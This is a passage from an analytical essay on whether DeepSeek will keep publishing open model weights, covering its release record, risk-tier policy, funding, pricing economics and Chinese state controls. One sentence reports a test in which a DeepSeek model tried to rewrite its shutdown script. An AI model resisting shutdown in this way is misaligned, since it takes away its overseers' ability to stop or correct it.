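Staff may have more influence, because they can leave. China Newsweek lists several who have, including Guo Daya, a main contributor to V3 and R1, who joined ByteDance. ByteDance keeps its leading models closed, so openness was evidently not enough to keep him at DeepSeek. A former research intern told the magazine that he had joined to pursue AGI and build large models from scratch, and didn't mention open weights. Some researchers who joined for the mission might therefore accept a closed model if it brought AGI closer. Many employees also hold share options, so they gain financially from whatever raises the company's value.

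OpenAI's staff showed how strong employee pressure can be. In November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive, and the board gave in. Employees did not put similar pressure on the company to release open weights.

Reputation is the remaining check. If a company known for openness closed its models, it would disappoint developers who had built products on them, and they could move to a competitor. But ChatGPT became the best-known AI product in the world even though critics have mocked OpenAI's name for years.

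### OpenAI: openness with a private end date

OpenAI introduced itself on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research company. It promised that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" and that it would share any patents with the world. It did not promise to publish an AGI, although many readers took its name to mean that it would.

Three weeks later, on 2 January 2016, OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, emailed Elon Musk and other founders that "it will make sense to start being less open" as the company got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was fine not to share the science. He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term, because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied, "Yup." OpenAI published the exchange in March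 2024 in response to a lawsuit from Musk.

OpenAI then became less open in steps.

- In February 2019 it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing the risk of misuse. It published the weights that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.
- In March 2019 it created a profit-making arm, and in July it accepted $1 billion from Microsoft.
- In June 2020 it offered GPT-3 only through an API. It explained that the income would pay for research, that few outsiders could run such a large model, and that it could cut off abusers.
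- In March 2023 it withheld even the size of GPT-4, citing competition as well as safety.
- In August 2025 it published open weights again, with the gpt-oss models, and two days later launched the stronger GPT-5 as a closed model.

In 2019, OpenAI cited danger as its reason for being less open. Cost and competition became reasons too as its models improved and it needed more money. DeepSeek would face all of these pressures if it caught up with the leading American companies.

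Sutskever's email also shows that public statements may not reflect private plans, since OpenAI's founders were privately discussing an end to openness within a month of the announcement. Like Sutskever, Liang values openness partly because it helps him attract and keep researchers. But his leaked remarks to investors support his public statements. He defended openness at greater length than he ever had in public and gave no sign of planning to end it.

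### Meta: openness that did not threaten revenue

Zuckerberg published *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* on 23 July 2024, the day Meta released the weights of its largest Llama 3.1 model. He wrote that Meta was committed to open-source AI and could afford to be, because "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". The letter sounded unconditional, but in April he had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta had not committed to releasing everything it made and would hold a model back if a change in its abilities made release irresponsible.

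He put the exception in writing a year later, in *Personal Superintelligence*, published on 30 July 2025. He wrote that the benefits of superintelligence should be shared as broadly as possible, but that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". By then Meta had published two smaller Llama 4 models but delayed Behemoth, the much larger model it had used to train them. In 2026 Meta published some of its new models and kept others closed.

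Zuckerberg could fairly say that he never promised to publish everything, but anyone who relied only on his 2024 letter would have predicted Meta's later conduct badly. Growing capability doesn't fully explain the change, since Meta was behind its main competitors when he added the caution. Cost may explain more, because a company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on AI has a stronger reason to sell what it builds, which would undermine his 2024 argument.

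### DeepSeek's releases since R1

DeepSeek's record is much more consistent. ChinaTalk wrote in August 2026 that the company had released all its models since R1 under the MIT licence. The announcement dates below come from the list beside DeepSeek's R1 release notes (DeepSeek, 2025).

| Model | Announced | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | Same day |
| V3-0324 | 25 March 2025 | A day earlier |
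| R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | Same day |
| V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | Base version two days earlier |
| V3.2-Exp | 29 September 2025 | Same day |
| V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | Same day |
| V4, preview | 24 April 2026 | Same day |
| V4-Pro, finished version | 13 August 2026 | Preview weights open since April |
| V4.1-Flash | 10 September 2026 | Open before its October update |
| V4.1-Flash-1017 | 17 October 2026 | Open within three days |

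In 2025, outsiders could download the weights of DeepSeek's models as soon as paying customers could use the models, and twice they could download files before the official announcement. DeepSeek also published the weights of Speciale, a variant of V3.2 that was better at difficult reasoning. It offered Speciale through its API for only two weeks, but anyone who downloaded the weights could keep them.

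DeepSeek's latest release, V4.1-Flash-1017, went live on the company's website, app and developer platform on 17 October, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model*. Three days later, Brand and Lambert (2026) included it in their list of open releases, *Latest open artifacts (#25)*.

The clearest delay came before DeepSeek's R1. In November 2024 the company let the public use R1-Lite, its first reasoning model, on its chat site and promised that open models would follow. Two months later it published R1, a stronger successor.

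DeepSeek could keep releasing models this quickly partly because it published little about their dangers. When V3.2 came out, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out that the documentation mentioned no safety tests, though DeepSeek may have run some privately. Either way, the record up to then shows that DeepSeek published whatever it finished, but not what it would do with a model that failed a safety test.

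### Do outsiders get the model that staff use?

Liang told the investors that DeepSeek does not publish a weaker model than the one it deploys. The record supports him for finished models, but there is less evidence about unfinished ones. DeepSeek announced V3.2 and the V4 preview nearly five months apart, and its researchers must have worked with early versions of V4 for some of that time. China Newsweek reports that the finished V4-Flash, which DeepSeek opened for public testing on 31 July, had the same architecture and size as the preview but was much better at agent tasks after further training. So for a while DeepSeek had better versions in house than the ones it had published, as any developer does shortly before a release.

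The model outsiders download from DeepSeek also differs from the one on its website, because the online filters aren't included. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a test by Concordia AI in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script that would shut it down. It did so 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% with them.

DeepSeek has done a good deal to help outsiders run its models as well as it does. In late 2026 it published DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve its models to customers, and promised to add the code for future models. According to Global Times' *DeepSeek announces open-sourcing inference framework DeepInfer to reduce compute costs, energy consumption*, it also released a component that lets other companies' services respond to software the same way DeepSeek's own do.

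DeepSeek's decision to publish DeepInfer is some of the best evidence for Liang's sincerity. He was relying on DeepSeek's skill at running large models cheaply to keep it ahead of the companies that host them. Some of these had already undercut its prices, according to Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever*. Publishing DeepInfer gave those competitors part of that skill.

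### The rule against outside money

The main evidence against relying on Liang's word is that he relaxed a rule against fundraising, listing and commercialisation in June 2026, when DeepSeek completed its first outside funding round. Tencent Tech and the article translated by Sinocism attribute the rule to him.

The rule was directly connected to openness. GZERO Media's *DeepSeek says no to outside investment*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report from after R1's success, says Liang was turning investors away partly because he worried their money might change DeepSeek's practice of giving its models away. He later accepted outside investment.

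But the rule may never have been as strict as the press made it sound. In Tencent Tech's account of the investor meeting, Liang says DeepSeek has always commercialised its work, which is why it has consumers and business revenue. China Newsweek reports that his team talked to investors early on, but many venture capitalists were uneasy about funding research because they wanted products and a quick way to cash out. DeepSeek's early independence was therefore partly a choice and partly due to a lack of suitable investors.

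Liang probably changed course to keep his staff. People in the industry told the magazine that he did not need the money to train models, since High-Flyer's income could cover that. But employees' share options had no clear value while DeepSeek had neither outside investors nor plans to list, and competitors were offering its researchers large salaries. Liang, who considers a stable team DeepSeek's one core interest, said the round had reduced the risk of losing people. He relaxed one principle to protect the team and might relax another for the same reason. Openness appears to help him keep staff now, but it could make that harder if a competitor used DeepSeek's published weights to overtake it, or if DeepSeek could no longer match other companies' pay.

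### The December policy

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. The company reaffirmed its commitment to open weights and introduced separate approvals for offering a model online and for publishing its weights. As Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) points out, DeepSeek has not closed any particular model. But it can now approve a model for its own website and API without allowing anyone to download it.

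DeepSeek will place each new model in one of three tiers, with a separate rating for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

1. L1 models are weaker than the strongest open-weight model in the area concerned. DeepSeek may publish them after its standard safety assessment.
2. L2 models match or beat the strongest open-weight model but fall short of the closed frontier. DeepSeek must analyse how close they come to its red lines, reduce the risks and get approval from its ethics committee.
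3. L3 models match or beat the leading closed models. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek cannot publish their weights without documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin.

Before deciding whether to publish a model, DeepSeek will test it without the filters that protect its online service. If the remaining risk is too high, it can pause the release, switch to another version or remove dangerous abilities, according to Phoenix Tech's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). The last two options could make the public model weaker than the one DeepSeek has built, so Liang's claim that the two are the same may not hold for future models.

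The policy also bears on whether Liang would publish a model that improves itself, which no investor asked him in May. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek lists autonomous self-improvement under loss of control. If a DeepSeek model could improve itself at least as well as the leading closed models can, it would be L3, and the company would have to keep the weights private unless it could show a safety margin. Liang said the strongest model would "probably" be open, but the policy now makes a formal exception that covers the kind of AGI he described.

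However, both yardsticks change over time. If DeepSeek had an L2 model and Moonshot published a stronger one first, DeepSeek's model would become L1, although it would be as dangerous as before. A model that DeepSeek withholds as L3 could fall to L2 within months as closed competitors improve, which would make it easier to publish. DeepSeek could then remain an open-weight company while publishing its best models only once they are no longer among the world's best.

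The tiers don't oblige DeepSeek to publish a model that passes. Liu Xiaojie (刘晓洁, 2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management, safety, legal, product and other teams, with outside experts invited when necessary. A committee of mostly insiders is unlikely to overrule a founder with two-thirds of the shares. Liu doubts that AI companies will strictly keep self-imposed promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

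DeepSeek promises that the documentation for each future release will state which risks it evaluated and why it chose to publish, so outsiders could easily notice a missing statement. But ChinaTechNews notes that the company relies on expert judgement without fixed numerical limits and has not committed to publishing its full analysis for the top tier. Outsiders would therefore struggle to tell if DeepSeek withheld a model to make money but cited safety as the reason.

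### Does the American pattern apply to DeepSeek?

DeepSeek's conduct in 2026 looks in some ways like an early stage of what happened at OpenAI and Meta. It took outside money in June, and in December it wrote down an exception to its promise of openness for its most capable models, as Zuckerberg had done in 2025. DeepSeek's conditions are far more specific than his, and they may simply be good safety practice, since it would be worse to keep the promise by publishing every model regardless of danger.

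Liang's defenders can answer that he has kept this promise under pressure. DeepSeek kept publishing models after it took the money, even as other companies undercut its prices. Bloomberg reports that it also suffered a five-hour outage in that time, which some experts blamed on a shortage of computing power. ChinaTalk writes that his conviction is hard to doubt, given how much of his own wealth he has invested.

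Six months is a short test, though. OpenAI created its for-profit arm 15 months before it launched GPT-3 without releasing the weights. DeepSeek has also not yet had to release a model that is clearly better than its competitors' models. Tom's Hardware reports that V4.1-Flash-1017 scored 45 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 58 for the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

Two American cases are too few to settle the matter, and they are well known largely because the companies changed course. Other companies fit the pattern less well. Baidu moved towards openness, Alibaba has opened one flagship and closed the next, and the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, has gone on publishing its models with their training data and code. Nobody has counted all the AI companies that promised openness and checked how many kept their word, so there is no failure rate to apply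 to DeepSeek. The cases do show that a founder can sincerely favour openness while it suits his company and still close a later model. Liang's record is good evidence that DeepSeek's next model will be open if it trails the best closed ones, but much weaker evidence that a model that leads them would be open.

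## Whether releasing the strongest model still pays

DeepSeek gives its models to companies that compete with it to sell them. Liang told investors that this had no effect on DeepSeek's revenue, and he described a pricing rule that can be used to check the claim. The rule works as long as DeepSeek can run its models far more cheaply than other companies can and accepts its current margins. It does not cover a model that is mainly valuable for developing the next one.

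### How a free model earns money

A company that publishes a model's weights can still charge for running it. Many customers would rather pay for an API than buy servers and hire people to maintain them. Alibaba can also rent machines to customers who run its models themselves, and Moonshot's licence requires large hosts to negotiate a separate agreement.

DeepSeek relies mainly on its API for revenue. Its MIT licence lets a bank run the model on its own servers for free, so ChinaTalk infers that the business customers Liang called his biggest source of revenue must be buying API access. Liang spoke of a few hundred million dollars from businesses in 2026, and China Money Network's *DeepSeek Prepares for $71 Billion IPO Amid Rising Valuation* (2026) puts annual revenue at $400 million to $500 million. According to Huxiu's summary of the transcript, he thought recurring revenue of $1 billion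 a year would cover all expenses, including research.

That target may already be too low. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek set to raise at least $15 billion in Tencent-backed funding* reports that the company is building a data centre in Inner Mongolia for at least 160,000 of Huawei's top AI chips.

### The ten-month rule

Liang said DeepSeek sets its API prices so that newly bought servers earn back their cost in ten months. He considered this a reasonable profit given the risk and the earlier investment, although DeepSeek would spread the cost over three or five years in its accounts. When someone at the meeting wrote on the screen that ten months was too profitable, he agreed there was room to cut prices.

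At that rate, the servers bring in six times their cost over five years, or 60 months, and 3.6 times over three years. The five-year figure matches the "six times" in Li and Wen's excerpts, which suggests that the transcription software got the numbers right. Liang called the sixfold figure profit, but after paying for the servers the profit is five times their cost.

Suppose DeepSeek needs servers costing 100 million yuan to handle some amount of traffic. The servers earn 10 million yuan a month, or 600 million if they last five years. Another company that downloads the model and charges the same price will also earn 600 million from the same amount of traffic. If its less efficient software requires servers costing 400 million, it still makes a profit of 200 million. It breaks even if its servers cost 600 million, six times as much as DeepSeek's. If the servers last only three years, it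 earns 360 million and loses money once they cost more than 3.6 times as much as DeepSeek's.

Liang said that companies such as Alibaba and Tencent lacked DeepSeek's optimisations and would have costs several times higher, so outside hosts could not make a profit. This is true only if their costs are more than 3.6 times DeepSeek's when servers last three years, or more than 6 times when servers last five.

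The limit also depends on the price DeepSeek charges, as the table shows.

| DeepSeek's price | Its servers pay for themselves in | Host's break-even cost over five years | Host's break-even cost over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the present price | 20 months | 3 times DeepSeek's | 1.8 times |
| Present price | 10 months | 6 times | 3.6 times |
| Double | 5 months | 12 times | 7.2 times |
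| About 17 times | 18 days | 100 times | 60 times |

The last row is Liang's own example of when openness would hurt. He said that if DeepSeek wanted a hundredfold return, a host with twenty times DeepSeek's costs could undercut it. That host could match DeepSeek's price and still take in five times what it had spent.

He also told the investors that demand hardly responds to price at the present level, so doubling the price would nearly double revenue. A company with a closed model could raise its price and earn that extra revenue, provided no competitor had an equally good model. If DeepSeek raised its price, more companies would start hosting its open model themselves.

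DeepSeek's own figures from February 2025 suggest a similar margin. In an analysis cited by ChinaTalk, DeepSeek calculated that R1's API would bring in $562,027 a day if every user paid R1's full price, a profit of 545%, or revenue of about 6.5 times cost. The calculation counted people who used DeepSeek's app for free, so the company actually earned much less.

### When another host can undercut DeepSeek

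The rule includes only the cost of servers. If power and staff cost half as much as the hardware over five years, a host breaks even at four times DeepSeek's costs instead of six. A host also takes years to recover its money. If it wants a return of 10% a year, the limits of 6 and 3.6 times DeepSeek's costs fall to about 4.5 and 3, excluding power and staff.

Prices are unlikely to hold for five years either. Liang has already cut one model's price to a quarter of what it was. If he did that again after a year and traffic stayed the same, servers bought at the start would bring in only 2.4 times their cost over five years. All of this makes business harder for inefficient hosts, as Liang claimed, though a price cut would hurt DeepSeek too.

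DeepSeek has to pay for its researchers and experiments out of its margin, while companies that host its models get them for free. A host can therefore be somewhat less efficient than DeepSeek and still charge less than DeepSeek needs to.

A host that runs the model as cheaply as DeepSeek does would be a much bigger problem, because it could charge a sixth of DeepSeek's price and still recover the cost of its servers over five years. Some hosts have already undercut DeepSeek, so either Liang was wrong that none of them could profit, or they are losing money to win customers.

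Liang expected DeepSeek to keep its cost advantage because commercial developers have little reason to make their models cheap to run. "低成本了，你还赚什么钱？" he asked ("If costs are low, what money is left to make?"). That may be true of a company selling a model nobody else offers, but hosts of an open model all sell the same thing, so they compete largely on price. This gives them a strong reason to lower their costs, and DeepSeek's own DeepInfer software will help them do it.

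In Momentum Works' translation, Liang says that only time and cost separate model companies. When DeepSeek publishes a model on launch day, it gives up most of its time advantage over other companies that host the model and has to rely on cost.

### The two funding rounds

DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan in June 2026, in its first funding round open to outside investors. Tencent Tech lists 20 billion from Liang, 10 billion from Tencent, 5 billion from the battery maker CATL, 3 billion each from NetEase, JD.com and IDG Capital, and 1 billion from a state AI investment fund.

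A larger round followed in the autumn. Liu Xiaojie's *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？31家出资方浮出水面* (2026) cites reports that DeepSeek raised about 105.5 billion yuan, with around 10 billion each from Tencent and CATL and 27% from state-owned investors. DeepSeek has not confirmed the sums, but registration records confirm many of the investors. These include the social media company Xiaohongshu and the investment firm Boyu Capital, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*.

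| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | June 2026 | November 2026 |
| Total raised | About 51 billion yuan | About 105.5 billion yuan |
| Tencent | 10 billion | About 10 billion |
| CATL | 5 billion | About 10 billion |
| Reported valuation | 330 to 370 billion | 608 to 616 billion |

Liu gives the second valuation as 615.5 billion yuan, and 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】DeepSeek據報募資1055億元，最新估值或達6078億元* (2026) gives 607.8 billion. The partnership that holds the new investors' money owns 17.265% of DeepSeek. If it paid 105.5 billion yuan for that stake, the company is worth about 611 billion, so either figure is plausible.

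Some English reports are wrong by a factor of about ten. China Money Network wrote in July that DeepSeek was in talks to raise at least 480 billion yuan, or $71 billion. *DeepSeek IPO looms as it chases a $71bn valuation* (Dina, 2026) gives $71 billion as the valuation DeepSeek wanted. The company was then trying to raise only about 50 billion yuan. Because of this error, China Money Network's revenue figure deserves some caution, though it fits what Liang told the investors.

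DeepSeek's new shareholders have little say. Outside money comes without votes, and Zheng (郑, 2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, reports only one exception, the state AI fund's investment in the first round. 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄* adds that second-round investors could negotiate almost nothing and received limited information. DeepSeek could also choose its investors, and it reportedly rejected private funds that had raised money from individuals, according to Mint's *DeepSeek doubles funding target to $15 billion ahead of 2027 IPO*.

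Second-round investors also could have known Liang's views before they bought shares, since his remarks about openness and modest profits had circulated widely on Chinese social media since July. They may agree with him or expect him to change his mind once there is more money to be made.

### What a listing would change

Liang has hired the investment bank CITIC Securities to prepare DeepSeek's listing on the STAR Market, Shanghai's exchange for technology companies. Liu reports that DeepSeek plans to file its prospectus at the end of 2026 and list in 2027. In September it appointed its first chief financial officer, Yan Wentao, a former partner at the venture capital firm GL Ventures.

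Public shareholders would be buying at a very high valuation. The Straits Times puts DeepSeek's valuation at $86 billion, which is 170 to 215 times the revenue reported in July. If investors eventually valued the company at 30 times its annual profit, it would need to earn a profit of almost $2.9 billion a year to be worth that much, around six times its current revenue.

DeepSeek could try to get there by selling many more tokens at the ten-month price. But Liang told the investors that business demand is growing fast but has a ceiling with today's technology, and that lower prices would add little to it. Without much higher sales, DeepSeek needs either higher margins, which are hard to keep with open weights, or a breakthrough on the way to AGI. In NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek To Raise Over $12 Billion In Tencent-Backed Funding*, the Bloomberg Intelligence analysts Robert Lea and Jasmine Lyu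 also wonder how DeepSeek will balance shareholders' demands for profit against low prices.

Other shareholders could not outvote Liang. Even if DeepSeek issued new shares equal to 10% of the enlarged company, he would still hold about 61%, down from 67.4%. But shareholders could sell their shares, and a falling share price would reduce the value of his employees' options. Liang took outside money largely to keep those employees, so he would find a falling price hard to ignore.

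In May, an investor asked Liang how he would balance AGI research against the capital markets. "We want it all," he answered, according to Momentum Works' translation. He thought DeepSeek might be close to making a profit by 2027. He said that if technical progress stopped altogether, DeepSeek could put all its effort into selling API access, which would be enough to support a listed company.

That fallback is less safe than he made it sound. While DeepSeek keeps releasing new models, other hosts have to keep learning how to run them efficiently. If progress stopped, they would have years to optimize the same published model, and their costs would probably approach DeepSeek's. Prices would then fall towards the cost of running the servers. Selling API access would support a listed company much better if the last model were closed.

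Liang also contrasted DeepSeek with Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory, which he said did not need to commercialise its work. DeepSeek has to do so to survive. He believed that many great companies had done better commercially because they wanted something besides profit. That may be true, but it supports pursuing research more than it supports openness, because DeepSeek could pursue AGI just as seriously with closed models.

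### A model that speeds up AI research

Liang told the investors that AI was already very useful in DeepSeek's research, although it still worked alongside people rather than on its own. A model that could do much of the research itself would give DeepSeek another use for its chips besides serving customers. DeepSeek has not said how it would divide its chips between the two, so the commercial case is an inference.

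Under the pricing rule, a server pays for itself in ten months, so it earns roughly a tenth of its purchase price every month. If the same server could do research worth more than that, DeepSeek would gain more by using it for research than for answering customers. Research that brought AGI closer could easily be worth more, since Liang considers today's revenue trivial compared with what AGI will bring. In *AI 2027*, a forecast published in 2025 as a fictional scenario, a leading American company holds back a new model partly to concentrate on AI research.

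But this is only an argument for selling less API access. Publishing weights uses none of DeepSeek's servers, so the company could release the model and still use all its chips for research, though it would lose its head start.

Suppose DeepSeek and a competitor each need six months to develop a new generation of models, and DeepSeek then builds a model that cuts that time to three months.

- If DeepSeek keeps the model private, it completes four generations in the next year and the competitor completes two.
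- If it publishes the weights immediately, both complete four.
- If it waits three months, it completes four and the competitor three and a half.

The example assumes that both companies have enough chips and that each generation brings the same speed-up. If each new model speeds up research more than the last, a short delay is worth more. Even a company that intends to publish everything would then have a good reason to wait.

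Chip scarcity weakens the case for secrecy. Liang said in May that chips were so hard to buy that spending 20 billion yuan on them by the end of the year would be an excellent result. A model that could propose a thousand experiments a day would be of limited use to DeepSeek if the company had only enough chips to run ten. If DeepSeek released the model, outsiders could run some of the other experiments on their own machines, and DeepSeek could learn from any results they published. But if continual learning needs ideas more than chips, as Liang believes, a private model that is good at generating ideas could help DeepSeek a great deal.

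DeepSeek also needs outsiders to make Huawei's chips easier to use. ChinaTalk reports that Liang bought them mainly to support a Chinese hardware ecosystem. Developers who adapt an open DeepSeek model to those chips improve software that DeepSeek will depend on in Inner Mongolia. But they could do much of this with an older or smaller model, so the need for their help is a weak reason to release the strongest one.

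Openness helps DeepSeek keep researchers, but that would matter less if models did most of the research, because the company would need fewer people and lose less if some left.

Whether DeepSeek should publish a model that can automate research depends mostly on its position in the race. Publishing makes commercial sense while DeepSeek is behind, perhaps after a short delay. It makes much less sense if DeepSeek takes the lead, because it would then be giving a better research tool to American companies that have, by Liang's rough estimate, twenty times its computing power.

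DeepSeek could also sell access to such a model and keep the weights private, which its December policy allows if the model is too risky to publish. No other host could then offer the model, so DeepSeek could charge more. Inc. Russia (2026) suggests that corporate customers would become more dependent on DeepSeek's own service, while those that must keep their data in-house could switch to open models from Alibaba or Moonshot. DeepSeek would lose little revenue from those that switch, because companies that run its models on their own servers already pay it nothing.

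## How the state could stop a release, and what might lead it to

DeepSeek could keep its strongest model private for commercial reasons, but the party-state could also make that decision for it. Webster has no doubt that Beijing can stop a company from publishing weights, "whether through legal or other means". Officials have at least seven tools they could use, but they designed most of these for other purposes, such as policing chatbots or foreign takeovers, so few apply directly to publishing weights.

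| Lever | What it rests on | Does it reach weights? | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export control | Foreign Trade Law and the catalogue of restricted technologies | Yes, until they are public | Same day for registration; weeks for an ordinary licence |
| Generative-AI registration | Interim Measures of 2023 | No, it covers services to the public in China | Often months |
| National security law | National Security Law of 2015 | Possibly, as a "key technology" | No fixed timetable |
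| Investment review | Foreign-investment review measures; rules of June 2026 | No, it covers ownership | About four months for Manus |
| State shareholding | The company's own articles | Only if the state holds a veto | One board meeting |
| Travel limits | Exit and Entry Administration Law | No, they cover people | Immediate |
| Informal instruction | Practice | Yes, until they are public | Hours or days |

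### Export controls

The October draft is the only one of these legal tools that names model weights. The catalogue it would amend is based on Article 20 of the Foreign Trade Law, according to IT之家's copy of the ministry's answers. Beijing has used the catalogue at short notice before. In 2020 it added algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner, ByteDance, sold the app's American assets, according to The Straits Times. ByteDance promptly said it would comply with the catalogue change.

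China's regulations on technology trade give officials 30 working days to decide whether a company may negotiate the export of a restricted technology. If they approve, the company signs a contract and waits up to 15 more working days for the licence. This procedure is hard to apply to an open release, which has no buyer to negotiate or sign a contract with. The regulations also define an export as a transfer through trade, investment, or economic and technical cooperation, and posting a model online for free may not count as any of these.

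The draft appears to treat open-sourcing as an export, since it offers automatic licences for it. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give licensing model weights abroad as an example of what companies must already register. DeepSeek's MIT licence lets anyone in the world use its models, so it arguably counts as licensing abroad. According to Akin, the ministry can add activities to the registration duty by announcement, so it could settle the matter quickly if a company argued otherwise.

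Under the draft, officials could also block a release without changing any rule, by deciding that a general model is a prohibited technology, which automatic licences don't cover. According to Akin's summary, the draft restricts AI that helps find software vulnerabilities, and prohibits AI that writes malicious code able to attack critical infrastructure if the AI meets certain thresholds. A strong coding model may be able to do both.

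The state could also stop a release because of the model's training data. The draft would ban exports of models offered as services after training on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law, and restrict exports of those trained on "important data". The law firm points out that a developer could need a licence even if the original data never left China. The restriction would not apply if important data made up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the developer met several other conditions, or if the data was lawfully public. Outsiders could hardly check a ruling on this, because companies rarely publish their training data.

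If the catalogue proved too slow or too narrow, the government could turn to the Export Control Law, which covers goods and technologies with military uses. Article 9 of that law allows temporary controls on unlisted technologies for up to two years.

### Pressure on the company and its people

The Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator. The measures exempt developers who don't offer services to the public there, so they do not prohibit a company from uploading weights to Hugging Face. But regulators could suspend the chatbot and API that DeepSeek runs in China, and the API is its main source of revenue.

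The National Security Law is much broader. Article 59 provides for security reviews of "key technologies" and of any other major activity that may affect national security. It contains no procedure for model weights, but officials would probably not need one. One of Reuters' sources described a proposal to make leaking or stealing AI technology an offence under this law. That is less relevant to a founder's promise to open-source a model, because a company that publishes its own model has neither stolen nor leaked it, unless the state has already told it to keep the weights secret.

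The state can also buy influence. In 2021 a state-backed fund took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats. The state AI fund invested 1 billion yuan in DeepSeek for roughly 0.3% of the company, and is the only outside investor reported to have votes. A shareholder with a stake that small can't block anything unless the company's articles give it special rights, but the stake does give officials an ordinary reason to ask what DeepSeek plans to release.

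Travel limits make it harder for researchers to leave China and continue an open project elsewhere, though they don't prevent an upload, which takes only an internet connection. Article 12 of the Exit and Entry Administration Law lets the government stop citizens from leaving if it believes they might endanger national security. The Information reported in March 2025 that DeepSeek had restricted some employees' foreign travel and that High-Flyer was holding passports.

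Officials can often influence companies without using formal powers, by summoning executives to a talk (*yuetan*, 约谈) and explaining what they expect. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told Alibaba, ByteDance and others to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. No published rule banned the purchases. Officials could tell a company to delay a model in the same way, and outsiders might never learn of it, because the company could cite technical problems or its own safety policy.

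Liang told his investors that the government "won't give [them] a cent" if DeepSeek fails. ChinaTalk advises against taking this literally, given how much coercive power the Party has over a small laboratory. The remark also doesn't show whether DeepSeek would have to obey the government, since a company that takes no state money can still be unable to refuse the state's orders.

### Why officials have to act before the upload

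Once a model is public, neither the state nor the developer can fully recall it. The state could order Chinese websites to delete the files, but it could not delete copies abroad. The October draft reflects this limit by leaving technology that is already public outside the controls.

A company that expects a stricter rule therefore has a reason to publish before it takes effect. ChinaTalk noted that the draft created this incentive, since companies could read it at least a month before it could become final. The ministry partly addressed this by requiring companies to register exports at once, including those that had begun but not finished. Registration gives officials notice of a release and time to call the company.

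Each model also needs its own decision. The draft uses a model's world ranking at the time of export, so approval for one model would not cover a stronger successor. An upgrade with new weights could also need a new registration. A ban on DeepSeek's next model would still leave people free to use all the earlier ones.

A founder could defy the state by uploading the files. Nobody could reverse this, so it is the only way he could be certain of keeping his promise. He would face punishment afterwards. The regulations on technology trade provide for criminal liability when a company exports a prohibited or restricted technology without permission, and the possible charges include smuggling and illegal business. He would need his employees' help, and they would face some of the same danger.

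### Ant and Manus

In November 2020 Ant Group, the payments and lending company affiliated with Alibaba, was about to raise more than $34 billion by listing in Shanghai and Hong Kong. Its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised financial regulators in a public speech on 24 October. On 2 November four regulators summoned him and two Ant executives to a meeting. The Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day, two days before trading was due to begin. It said the meeting and a changing regulatory environment might mean Ant no longer qualified to list.

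Although Ma controlled Ant, regulators made the company reorganise under stricter financial supervision, and he gave up control in 2023. The regulators had legitimate concerns, because banks and other partners funded almost all the loans Ant arranged, which left Ant with little of the risk. But the timing persuaded many people in Chinese business that Ant had lost its listing because of Ma's speech.

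Ant had planned to list on the STAR Market, where DeepSeek plans to list in 2027. Officials can stop DeepSeek's listing at any time before trading begins, as they stopped Ant's. Liang's employees are counting on the listing to give their options a clear value. He would therefore be unusually exposed to official pressure if a dispute about a release came up during the next year.

The comparison is imperfect because Ant needed permission to list, whereas a company can upload weights without anyone's cooperation. To stop a release, officials would have to know about it in advance. They would probably know in the case of a model as closely watched as DeepSeek's next one.

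The founders of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, built it in China and then moved it to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. According to ChinaTalk, China's commerce ministry examined the deal, and then the state planning agency led a security review. In April 2026 the agency ordered Meta to unwind the $2 billion purchase, according to Business Standard. Authorities also investigated whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved overseas had broken export-control law.

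In June 2026 the government issued broad new rules on overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology, data or national security. The October announcement went further by requiring companies to register before a foreign owner takes control of a listed technology. ChinaTalk thinks this effectively turns the Manus decision into a general rule, and that a company could no longer avoid Beijing's control by reincorporating abroad.

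The Manus case concerned a sale to an American competitor, not open weights. But it means that if Beijing forbade Liang or Yang to publish a model, he could not easily move his company to Singapore and publish it from there.

### What might lead Beijing to act

Webster offers four hypotheses about why Beijing has allowed open releases so far and what could lead it to stop allowing them. They draw on a year of conversations with Chinese and foreign experts, and he presents them only as hypotheses.

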